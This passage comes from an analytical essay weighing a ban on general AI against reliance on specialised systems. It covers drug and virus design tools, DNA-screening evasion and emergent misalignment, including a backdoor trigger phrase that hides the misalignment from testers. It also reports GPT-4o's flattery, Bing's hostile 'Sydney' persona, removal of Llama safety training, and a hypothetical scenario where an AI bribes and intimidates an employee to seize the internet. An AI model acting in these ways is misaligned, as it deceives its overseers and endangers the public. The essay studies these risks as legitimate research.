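Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that limited resources favour specialists. An animal that can live anywhere is usually less suited to each place than the animals that live only there. Similarly, a network that learns many unrelated tasks has to divide its capacity among them, and learning one task can make it worse at another (negative transfer). Some large models avoid this by sending different questions to different parts of the network, which Goldfeder and colleagues take as evidence that even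 general models specialise internally. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would ever predict protein structures as well as AlphaFold.

They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best at every possible problem. This is a good objection to defining general intelligence as skill at literally everything, but a poor one to a general system that people might build. The theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, nearly all of which are meaningless. The problems people care about have a lot in common, and one method might be the best at most of them.

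Negative transfer is a better argument, but learning several tasks together can also help. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that it can when the tasks share an underlying structure, and Michaud's networks are an extreme case of that. Learning to do laundry probably teaches a network nothing about proteins, but learning physics might teach it something.

One objection to specialised systems comes from what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson". Over decades of AI research, methods that used more computing power have tended to beat methods that relied on experts' knowledge of the subject. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton, but reply that his lesson is about how much expert knowledge engineers build into a system, not how many subjects the system learns. This seems right, because a protein predictor can still benefit from being trained only on proteins, even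 if engineers need to know less and less about proteins to build it.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk dispute a different part of the argument, the claim that human intelligence is specialised. They say that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and that even Carlsen is bad at chess by a computer's standards. The dispute is mostly about what "general" means. A human engineer is useful because she can do many things passably, even if she is bad at chess.

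Getahun (2026) makes a more practical reply in a blog post that borrows the paper's title, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. He argues that engineers can make general AI cheaper and more reliable, whereas animals cannot change the limits they live under. He adds that building one specialist at a time would take too long to meet most needs. Falling costs support his argument. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. Specialised systems would get cheaper too, and might always cost less than general ones. But if the saving were only a fraction of a cent per question, few hospitals would buy twenty specialised systems to get it.

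The main difficulty in using the paper to support a ban is that it proposes building a general learner. It defines "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people cannot do, and it proposes measuring this intelligence by how fast it learns. Each copy might specialise, but the underlying learner would be as general as the systems Yampolskiy fears. A copy that folds proteins would not be safe if it could learn superhuman hacking within days. The paper therefore supports the claim that specialists perform well, but gives little reason to think people can do without a general system behind them.

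### General models that use specialised tools

Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining specialised systems when a job needs several of them. Increasingly, a general model does the combining. In the Virtual Lab, which researchers at Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub described in *Nature* in 2025, several copies of a general language model acted as a research team designing nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, against new variants of the COVID-19 virus. The models chose AlphaFold and two other specialised programs and wrote the code to link them. Human scientists made and tested the 92 resulting designs, and two bound the newer variants better than the nanobodies they were based on.

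The specialised programs did the work that needed superhuman skill, and the general model did what a competent computational biologist could have done more slowly. On this evidence, researchers without general models would still have produced the nanobodies, but later and with more human labour. Two out of 92 is a modest result, though not unusual in early drug research.

The strongest recent claim for a general model in biology is in dispute, and the case is too uncertain to count for much on either side. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group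 is right, Claude may have contributed much less than the announcement implied. Even if Anthropic is right, and a general model helped with a real discovery in a field where Yampolskiy expects specialised tools to be enough, specialised tools might have been able to do the same.

### Why tools turn into agents

Specialised systems could work well and still lose out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that tools that only give advice will lose to agents that act. One reason is economic and the other concerns intelligence.

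The economic reason is that people are slow. Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up part of a process. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a trading firm's software takes half the time needed for each decision, and the person who approves it takes the other half. Making the software faster can at most double the firm's speed. As the software improves, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, and the temptation to remove that person grows.

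People may also stop adding anything useful to the systems they work with. For some years after computers overtook human chess players, a person working with a program could beat a program alone. Gwern writes that from around 2007 the human partners increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He adds that advice is a substitute for what customers really want, just as directions are a substitute for arriving at a destination.

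His less familiar argument is about intelligence. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose only to give advice. So the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, and it will be better wherever choosing actions helps it learn. An agent can decide which examples to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question. Statisticians can learn the same amount from far fewer patients when a trial adapts as results come in.

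The claim that agents are at least as good as systems that only advise is true in principle, but it leaves out the harm that acting can cause. Gwern's version assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to do nothing. Where a wrong action can kill someone, a hospital may sensibly prefer a slightly worse system that only advises. Today's general models also gained much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, before developers trained them to act.

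Gwern's argument is about agency, and a system can gain agency without gaining breadth. A chess engine that learns by playing against itself chooses its own experiments but can still only play chess. A laboratory robot could choose its own chemistry experiments in the same way. Developers could therefore get many of the benefits Gwern describes from narrow agents. The economic argument does favour breadth, because a system that replaces a person has to do everything that person did, including tasks nobody wrote down. Michaud and colleagues similarly say that acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills.

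On Triggernometry (2026), Yampolskiy defined AGI as a "drop-in employee" whom a company could add to its messaging system and who would be helping within weeks, around the clock and for free. He asked why anyone would hire a human again. The appeal of such an employee weakens his own case for specialised systems, because a company that wants one will not be satisfied with a protein predictor. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are making AI more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. It adds that systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone intends this.

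The essay *Tools want to become agents* raises another possibility, that a tool might recommend putting itself in charge. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to let it run things. The tool could recommend this without any desire for power if it accurately assessed who would do the job best.

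### Whether narrow tools become general as they grow

Specialised tools might also become general by getting better. A system that predicts how a drug affects the liver needs some chemistry, and a better one may need physics, genetics and the medical literature. d3dev's *You Have TWO YEARS LEFT to Prepare*, an unofficial summary of a Yampolskiy interview, states that even narrow tools drift towards generality as they scale, citing a biology model as an example. If he said this, it is an important concession. But the wording is the summariser's, and it appears among notes on how intelligence grows with computing power, so it is weak evidence of what he thinks. On Triggernometry, Yampolskiy himself describes a shift "from narrow tools to more general tools to a complete general intelligence", but he is talking about where the industry is going, a direction that companies choose.

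According to the same summary, he says narrow AI would be worthwhile even if it gained us only five to ten years. That goal would make sense if he expected the tools to become more general eventually, and it is much more modest than the permanent solution he proposes elsewhere.

AlphaFold suggests that the drift is real but limited. It broadened within chemistry, from proteins to DNA and drug molecules, but learned nothing about persuading people or breaking into computers. A tool needs the knowledge relevant to its task, and many scientific tasks don't require knowledge of human affairs. The risk is greater for tools that have to learn from text. A medical system that learned from every published paper would also learn English, and probably a good deal about the people who write it.

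### Which benefits people would keep

Opponents of a ban often mention cures for diseases, but by Gwern's own argument, specialised systems may do better here than expected. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four in the laboratory and six in trials on patients. A specialised tool that made the laboratory work ten times faster would cut the total to 6.4 years. A superintelligence that did the laboratory work instantly would cut it to six, saving only about five months more, because most of the remaining time is spent waiting to see what happens to patients.

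A general system could gain much more by picking drugs that work. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, often because the human body behaves in a way nobody predicted. A system that understood the whole body might avoid many of those failures. Nobody knows whether a specialist trained on all of biology could do this, because nobody has built one that good. It is also uncertain whether a superintelligence could. Genewein and colleagues, who work for a company trying to build AGI, warn that even a system far beyond human level might not be able to cure ageing.

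Yampolskiy himself gives an example in which a specialised tool would fail. A Triggernometry presenter suggested a narrow AI to detect deepfakes, which are forged recordings of real people. Yampolskiy replied that forgers would use the detector's criteria to improve their forgeries until nobody could tell the difference. His own family relies on private passwords. A general system might do no better, since the forgers could have one too, but deepfake detection is still an exception to his claim that narrow tools can provide all the benefits. Defence against hackers may be another, because an attacker can switch from software to bribery, which a tool built only for software would not detect.

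The premise fails most clearly for general labour. Building one tool for each task won't produce a system that can do any office job, because much of the work is dealing with whatever comes up. Yampolskiy accepts this loss, and some people would call it a benefit, but a loss this large contradicts his claim that narrow systems would bring all the economic benefits. It still doesn't justify building a superintelligence, because general systems of about today's ability could do much of this work, and Genewein and colleagues expect them to become cheap even if the best models stop improving. The rules that Aguirre and Tegmark propose would allow these systems, but Yampolskiy's would not.

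In open-ended research, no one has made the comparison that matters most for the premise, which is between general models and scientists who have excellent specialised tools and as much money as the leading AI companies spend. General models now produce mathematics that specialised systems have not matched, and in biology they are starting to run the specialised tools. But scientists with those tools and that money might discover nearly as much. A government could test part of this by paying for a very large model trained only on mathematics and seeing how far it fell behind general models.

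## Whether specialised systems are safe and reversible

A model trained only on mathematics would be easy to trust, because its worst output would be a false proof. In chemistry and biology, people use a model's output to make physical things, some of which are dangerous. These fields are a hard test of the assumption that limiting a system's task also limits its consequences.

### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

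In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss arms control conference asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, to talk about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. Its researchers admitted that they had never thought about this. They had software that proposed new molecules and avoided toxic ones, so for the talk they changed it to favour toxic ones. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules, including a known chemical weapon and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. Fabio Urbina and three co-authors then published a paper about the experiment as a warning. King's College London summarises it in *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

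Nobody made or tested the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment therefore showed how easily someone could redirect such a model, but not that the new molecules were as poisonous as predicted. Within weeks, Von Csefalvay (2022) replied sceptically in *A different shade of grey*, calling AI-invented chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarking that the world already has enough ordinary ones. This is a fair point about how much the model added, because a group that wants a chemical weapon can choose a known one, and the main difficulty is making it.

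The experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that a tool is safe because its developers built it for a good purpose. The software had to recognise toxic molecules in order to avoid them. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) thinks this is true of biology in general. He argues in *Which Future?* that people benefit from understanding something like a drug's side effects only by learning to control them, and that anyone who can reduce a side effect can usually increase it. If he is right, developers cannot remove the dangerous knowledge from a drug-discovery model without making it worse at finding safe drugs.

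Urbina and his co-authors recommended that developers keep such models on their own servers and give outsiders access through an interface, so that someone can see how people use them. They also wanted a hotline for reporting suspicious work and better ethical training for scientists. These measures would help against misuse by outsiders but would do little to stop a company from misusing its own model.

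### Viruses that a model designed

*How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, describes AI tools for biology as "narrow but highly capable". One example is Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. It learned from about 128,000 genomes much as a chatbot learns from text. It counts as specialised because it cannot hold a conversation or plan a project, although its speciality covers most forms of life.

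Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute led a team that used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. The team released its results in September 2025 and published them in *Science* the following August. The models generated thousands of complete genomes resembling that of phiX174, a small, well-studied virus. The team picked nearly 300 and assembled 285. Sixteen produced working viruses, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some of these killed bacteria faster than phiX174 did, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to phiX174. Doctors may one day use such viruses to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

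Experts disagree about how much the models contributed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist in Barcelona, thinks the risk is lower than with ordinary language models because few designs work and a laboratory has to test each one. In the same piece, Simon Jackson, who studies phage therapy in New Zealand, notes that half of the working viruses had picked up mutations, so natural evolution may have helped to repair the designs. A reviewer on PREreview, a site where scientists comment on unpublished papers, praised the laboratory work but complained that the team had not compared its models with explicit baselines. Without that comparison, nobody can say how many working viruses the same skilled laboratory would have obtained by older methods.

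Simon Clarke, a microbiologist at the University of Reading, is more worried. He told the Science Media Centre that the technology to produce fitter viruses now exists and is more efficient than before, and that other scientists may be less careful than this team. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* suggests that some biological tools are dangerous mainly because they could let experts do things that nobody can do now. If so, it is not very reassuring that beginners cannot use them.

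The sceptics seem to have the stronger case at present. The experiment involved a tiny virus, a first-rate laboratory and designs that were over 90 percent similar to existing viruses. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* rightly cautions that it does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. But nobody knows how quickly the models will improve. In Pappas, *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, Allison Berke of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, says researchers do not have a good sense of whether the first signs of an ability to design viruses would mean a full ability in six months or a year.

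Most biological tools are much less worrying. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* puts 13 of 57 leading tools in its "Red" category. Most specialised systems may therefore be safe, even in biology, but a regulator would still have to find the exceptions.

### Safeguards against misuse

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data, and the finished model performs very badly on human viruses. Nielsen does not consider this a serious approach to safety. The developers released the model openly and acknowledge that further training might undo the precaution. Companies that develop gene therapies also have good reason to want a model that works well on human viruses. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues propose restricting access to the most dangerous training data, much as governments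 restrict access to the Ebola virus. NTI's *Developing guardrails for AI biodesign tools* recommends both technical limits inside the tools and controls on who may use them.

A design is harmless until someone makes it, and most laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. Many of these suppliers voluntarily check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that the checks missed them. The screening companies updated their software, but four common screening tools still missed an average of 3 percent of potentially dangerous sequences, according to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, wants the government to make screening compulsory. He explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that skip the checks can win customers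 from those that do them.

The United States took a step in this direction on 5 November 2026 with a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that the policy will take effect in stages over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed it but found some of the wording vague. He and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also regret that it does not cover foreign laboratories or researchers without federal funding. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI urges Congress to extend the rules to everyone. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that a bill before the Senate would do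 much of this by requiring all American suppliers to screen orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that foreign suppliers might then adopt the American rules to keep their American customers.

People who defend specialised systems can point to all this as evidence that ordinary precautions work. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, engineers who work on vaccine manufacturing and public health security observe that a dangerous design has to pass through several stages before it threatens anyone, and each stage gives people a chance to reduce the risk. A RAND report of August 2026 proposes nine ways to do so and calls AI-enabled biological weapons a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).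 This view is reasonable if governments adopt the measures. But screening and restricted access can only prevent harm, not reverse it, and the argument for specialised systems was that people could undo their mistakes.

### Products that copy themselves

A model may be easy to switch off while its products are impossible to recall. A manufacturer can stop making a harmful drug and collect the remaining pills, but nobody can collect a virus this way, because it multiplies wherever it finds a host. If the Arc Institute deleted Evo 2 from all its computers, the viruses that the team designed with the model would still multiply in any suitable bacteria they reached. This is no cause for alarm, because those viruses are harmless to people.

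Gene drives show how far a self-copying product can spread. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that is passed to nearly all of them, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals. Scientists hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills around 600,000 people a year. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London reported that a gene drive had wiped out populations of caged mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations.

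The arithmetic is simple if the drive always copies itself and does not harm its carriers. Let *q* be the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive at the start. After *n* generations of random mating, the share is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(2^*n*)

If the drive starts at 1 percent, it reaches about 47 percent after six generations and more than 99 percent after nine. Mosquitoes could go through nine generations in well under a year. An ordinary gene with no advantage would still be at around 1 percent. Real drives do less well, partly because populations can evolve resistance to them. Researchers have also designed drives that should die out by themselves, and others that could overwrite an earlier drive. But overwriting a drive still leaves engineered DNA in the wild, so the population does not return to its original state.

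Mirror bacteria would be worse. Many biological molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same forms for its proteins and DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, and that few natural predators could eat it. Nobody has made one, and the group thought it would take at least a decade. Some members had been working towards mirror life, but the group recommended that nobody create it unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

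Scientists developed gene drives and the idea of mirror bacteria without help from modern AI, and there is no known case of an AI system designing either. But a specialised tool could make such work easier even if it had no goals and knew nothing about people. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins raise a more immediate concern, that models that design viruses might produce new pathogens that spread "in ways that cannot be contained by existing countermeasures", according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. They oppose training models to design viruses that infect people, animals or plants.

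Checking the output is also harder than it was with AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins that already exist. A laboratory has to make a newly designed virus to find out whether it works. This is routine for a harmless phage, but testing a dangerous virus would mean creating it. A laboratory accident could then do harm before anyone had decided to release the virus. Yampolskiy has the same fear about testing a superintelligence.

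### General models with narrow jobs

Many products that companies sell as specialised are general models with extra training. For example, a company might train a language model further on thousands of legal contracts, a process called fine-tuning. The resulting model keeps most of its other knowledge, as does a general chatbot restricted to airline bookings. Fine-tuning can also change the model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the new task.

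In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an example of this, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In about 20 percent of its answers, the model did things like praise the enslavement of humans by AI or give dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers had selected those eight questions because they brought out the effect. On a broader set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent.

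Betley and his colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. These models did not become misaligned, which suggests that the misalignment depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as its flaws. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. It then gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

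Later experiments complicate the explanation, because they suggest that malicious examples are not necessary to produce misalignment. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports on models fine-tuned on harmless examples, either of aesthetic preferences or of scatological material. The researchers asked each model each of Betley's eight questions 150 times and had another AI system score the answers. After the aesthetic training, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 percent) were misaligned, compared with 47 of 1,039 (4.5 percent) after the scatological training. Other researchers had found about 4 percent after training a model on deliberately bad code. However, nearly a quarter of the answers in the aesthetic experiment were too incoherent to count, so the training may simply have damaged the model.

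Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the causes inside the network. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the network's internal activity in partly similar ways for the training examples and for unrelated questions. They could also partly predict how well the fine-tuned model would answer a question from how the model had processed it before fine-tuning. These results fit what Michaud and colleagues found when they tried to prune unwanted skills from a network. A general model's abilities overlap, so training meant to affect one may affect others.

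A company that checks its contract assistant only on contracts could easily miss such a change. AlphaFold cannot go wrong like this because it has no means of expressing opinions. The experiments therefore support Yampolskiy's rule against training on all available data. They are also evidence against treating every product with a narrow job as a specialised system. They do not show that the damage is permanent, and OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored its normal behaviour. A developer who notices the problem and still controls the model can probably correct it.

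### Specialised systems in combination

Even if each specialised system is safe, a group of them may not be. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general AI could first appear as a "patchwork" of less general agents with different skills, which pass work to one another, rather than as the single system that most safety research assumes. An agent that finds information, one that analyses it, one that writes software and one that deals with customers might together be able to run a business that none of them could run alone.

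Tomašev and his colleagues want developers to confine such agents to controlled markets, where people could audit their transactions and track their reputations. Ordinary safety tests would not be enough, because testing one agent reveals little about what the group can do. There are also too many combinations to test them all carefully. RAND's 57 leading biological tools can form 1,596 pairs and 29,260 groups of three, though most of these would be useless or harmless.

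General AI agents are increasingly good at combining specialised tools, as in the Virtual Lab. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI, warns that combining an agent with a biological tool may create greater risks than either poses alone. Many biological tools are hard to use, but an agent can help someone without the right training choose one, run it and interpret the results. It could also coordinate more complicated work for experts. The brief adds that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them.

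Defenders of specialised systems could reply that the general agent is the source of the danger here, which is another reason not to build general AI. This reply works for Yampolskiy's ban but less well for Aguirre and Tegmark's looser rules, because an agent can operate a biological tool without being superintelligent. Drexler's network of specialised services would raise similar problems if the services could call on one another freely.

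*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a scenario in which the distinction between narrow and general AI breaks down. Society lets narrow systems act freely in public but does not let general systems affect anyone without that person's consent. Companies secretly use general systems in public anyway when they can pass them off as narrow. They also build special facilities where general systems run whole businesses, and hire people to carry out the systems' instructions. These employees satisfy the rule that a human must be involved, but they make no real decisions.

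The scenario ends with the death of everyone on Earth. A narrow system that makes entertainment for social media has learned a human-like desire to survive from human behaviour. It decides that it needs more skills. It bribes and intimidates an employee of an AI company into copying a general system for it, and asks that system to take over the internet.

Critch and Tsimerman offer this as a possibility, not a forecast. The entertainment system is a weak example of narrow AI. It writes emails, understands its own situation and plans ahead, so it has many of the abilities that a specialised system is supposed to lack. The earlier part of the scenario is more believable. If the law allowed only narrow systems to act freely, companies would have a strong reason to describe general systems as narrow. A regulator who saw a system only in its official job might not notice, since a general model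 can easily behave like a specialised one.

### Harm without an adversary

Defenders of specialised systems can reply to most of these cases that people cause the harm, by misusing tools or using them carelessly, and that societies already have laws, inspectors and police to deal with dangerous tools. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, one of Urbina's co-authors, points out in Pappas's article that rules already cover laboratory safety, genetic modification and work with dangerous pathogens. In her view, the challenge is to connect these rules to the new ability to design biology on a computer.

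The defenders can also say that a specialised tool does not plan against the people who try to correct it. When Microsoft's researchers found the weakness in DNA screening, the companies could fix most of it without worrying that the protein-design software would look for another. A hostile superintelligence might have hidden the first weakness, and might look for another at once. This is a large advantage for specialised systems. None of the evidence about molecules, viruses or fine-tuned models suggests that AlphaFold or Evo 2 could resist being switched off.

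However, a person who misuses a tool can plan, learn and hide. Specialised tools could also upset the rough equality of power that, in Yampolskiy's argument, keeps dangerous people in check. Nielsen believes that bioengineering has already made it plausible for small groups to cause destruction that once required the resources of a great power. If a tool gave one person that much power, other people might not be able to restrain him in time, even though the tool had no goals.

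A pathogen can also be hard to defeat without being intelligent. Viruses evolve, and some become resistant to drugs or escape the protection of vaccines. People can sometimes eradicate a disease, but it may do too much harm first for its spread to count as reversible. Doctors have had a vaccine against smallpox since 1796, yet the disease killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980.

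The defenders' reply therefore succeeds for most specialised systems, including Urbina's molecule generator, whose products could do terrible harm but would not multiply. It also gives a good reason to prefer even the dangerous biological tools to a superintelligence, which could presumably design the same pathogens and also resist correction. But it does not support the general claim that people can undo the mistakes of specialised systems, because switching off a model that had helped someone make a new human pathogen would do little once the pathogen had spread.

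Nielsen goes further and treats loss of control over AI as one case of the wider problem that deep knowledge of the world may reveal cheap ways to destroy civilisation. The difficulty for Yampolskiy remains even if one doubts that such ways exist. His argument that some failures allow no second chance would also justify strict limits on a few specialised biological tools, which may not be the largest models or the ones that take the most computing power to train.

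## What can be undone after an AI system is deployed

No single action reverses the deployment of an AI system the way the undo button in a word processor restores a document exactly. A call for an "undo button" for AI could therefore mean withdrawing an answer, restoring an earlier version of the model, closing the service, recalling copies of the weights, helping people to manage without the system, or repairing what it did. If the system resists, somebody also has to stop it.

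### Answers, versions and services

Withdrawing an answer is easy until somebody has copied it or acted on it. An AI system's answers can be harder to withdraw, because developers train new models partly on text that old models produced. Before Microsoft corrected its Bing chatbot in 2023, users had published exchanges in which it called itself Sydney and was moody, defensive and sometimes hostile. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reports that this material entered the training data of later models, and that a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but Microsoft could not have withdrawn those answers even if the harm had been large.

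Restoring an earlier version worked well for OpenAI in 2025. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people excessively. It praised absurd business plans and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests before release, and early users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

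OpenAI had kept the old version, it controlled every copy of the new one, and the fault was so obvious that users were joking about it within days. The company might not have noticed a subtler fault for months. By then the previous version might have had the same fault, and businesses might have adapted their own software to the new version. The version a company restores may also be harmful. The parents of a 16-year-old who died two weeks before the April update have sued OpenAI, alleging that his conversations with GPT-4o contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility.

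A company can close a service if no version is good enough. In March 2016 Microsoft closed Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, within a day of launching it, because users had taught it to post racist messages. Nobody relied on Tay, and no one else had a copy.

Closing one company's service does not stop its competitors. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian politicians that the world needs an "off-switch" for the whole field, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He meant the technical, institutional and legal ability to restrict the most powerful general systems if governments ever decide to, and he said governments do not have this yet.

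### Copies that the developer does not control

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but it could not delete the ones people had already downloaded.

The developer cannot correct such copies either. Every ChatGPT user had the old GPT-4o back soon after OpenAI restored it, but people who have downloaded a Llama model can ignore any safer version that Meta publishes. They can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. A copied model may become more dangerous as people train it further or connect it to better tools.

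Not everyone who has the weights can use them, because the largest models need a server full of expensive chips. A government could make a leaked model harder to run by controlling who gets the chips. This would slow down individuals and small groups, but it probably wouldn't stop another government.

A developer that keeps its weights private may still lose them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks this could defeat an attempt to hold back a dangerous model. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that if developers built very powerful AI and then delayed its deployment, "there is a good chance those systems would leak or be stolen". The developer would then face a rival with the same model and perhaps less caution, and would find it very hard to keep its own copy switched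 off. A decision not to deploy a model is therefore reversible only if the developer can protect the model.

Nobody can recall the published weights of AlphaFold 2 or Evo 2. This hardly matters for AlphaFold 2, but it could for Evo 2 if somebody trained a copy on human viruses. How serious the problem is depends on what a copy can do, and copies of most specialised systems can do much less harm than copies of a general superintelligence.

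### People who rely on the system

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their working habits around the old model, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with two weeks' notice and despite renewed protests. By OpenAI's count, only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o on a given day.

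OpenAI was technically able to keep GPT-4o withdrawn in August. It restored the model because customers wanted it and hardly anyone thought it might cause a catastrophe. A company would presumably be less willing to do this if it knew that a model was dangerous. But people usually disagree about how dangerous a model is, and a popular one will have many defenders. Anthropic has chosen to keep its old model Claude Opus 3 available indefinitely, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #157*. This is considerate to the people who like it, though similar promises about more powerful models would make those models harder to withdraw.

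People come to depend on specialised systems too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had adopted an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the clinics adopted it and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients to groups at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. If the tool did cause the fall, a clinic that switched the tool off would be worse at finding adenomas than if it had never adopted it.

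A clinic could probably reverse this by having its doctors practise without the tool, since the task is narrow and plenty of people can still teach it. A company that had given most of its work to a general system would find this much harder, because the people who knew how the work fitted together might have left. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, an article sceptical of superintelligence, warns that executives may dismiss staff long before AI can replace them, and lose knowledge that nobody had written down. Such a company would depend on a system that did not work well.

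### Effects in the world

Stock exchanges can sometimes reverse what software has done. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, some American shares briefly traded for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled about 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from normal. They could do this because they had a record of every trade and who was on each side, and had the authority to cancel. Two years later, a faulty trading program cost the broker Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Knight stopped the program, but the authorities let most of the trades stand, and the firm needed a rescue within days.

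Many effects are harder to reverse than a trade. Nobody can bring back a patient who has died, make a rival forget a stolen secret or recall a self-copying organism. In these cases people can only limit further harm and compensate the victims.

Even rare mistakes add up when a system acts very often. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define irreversible decisions as those that people would expect to be very costly to reverse. If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to an irreversible loss, the probability that at least one of a million actions does so is about 63 percent. No human official makes a million important decisions, but a system used by thousands of companies might do so in a day. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because copies of one model have the same faults. Their mistakes would tend to happen together,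 so disasters would be rarer than the formula suggests, but larger.

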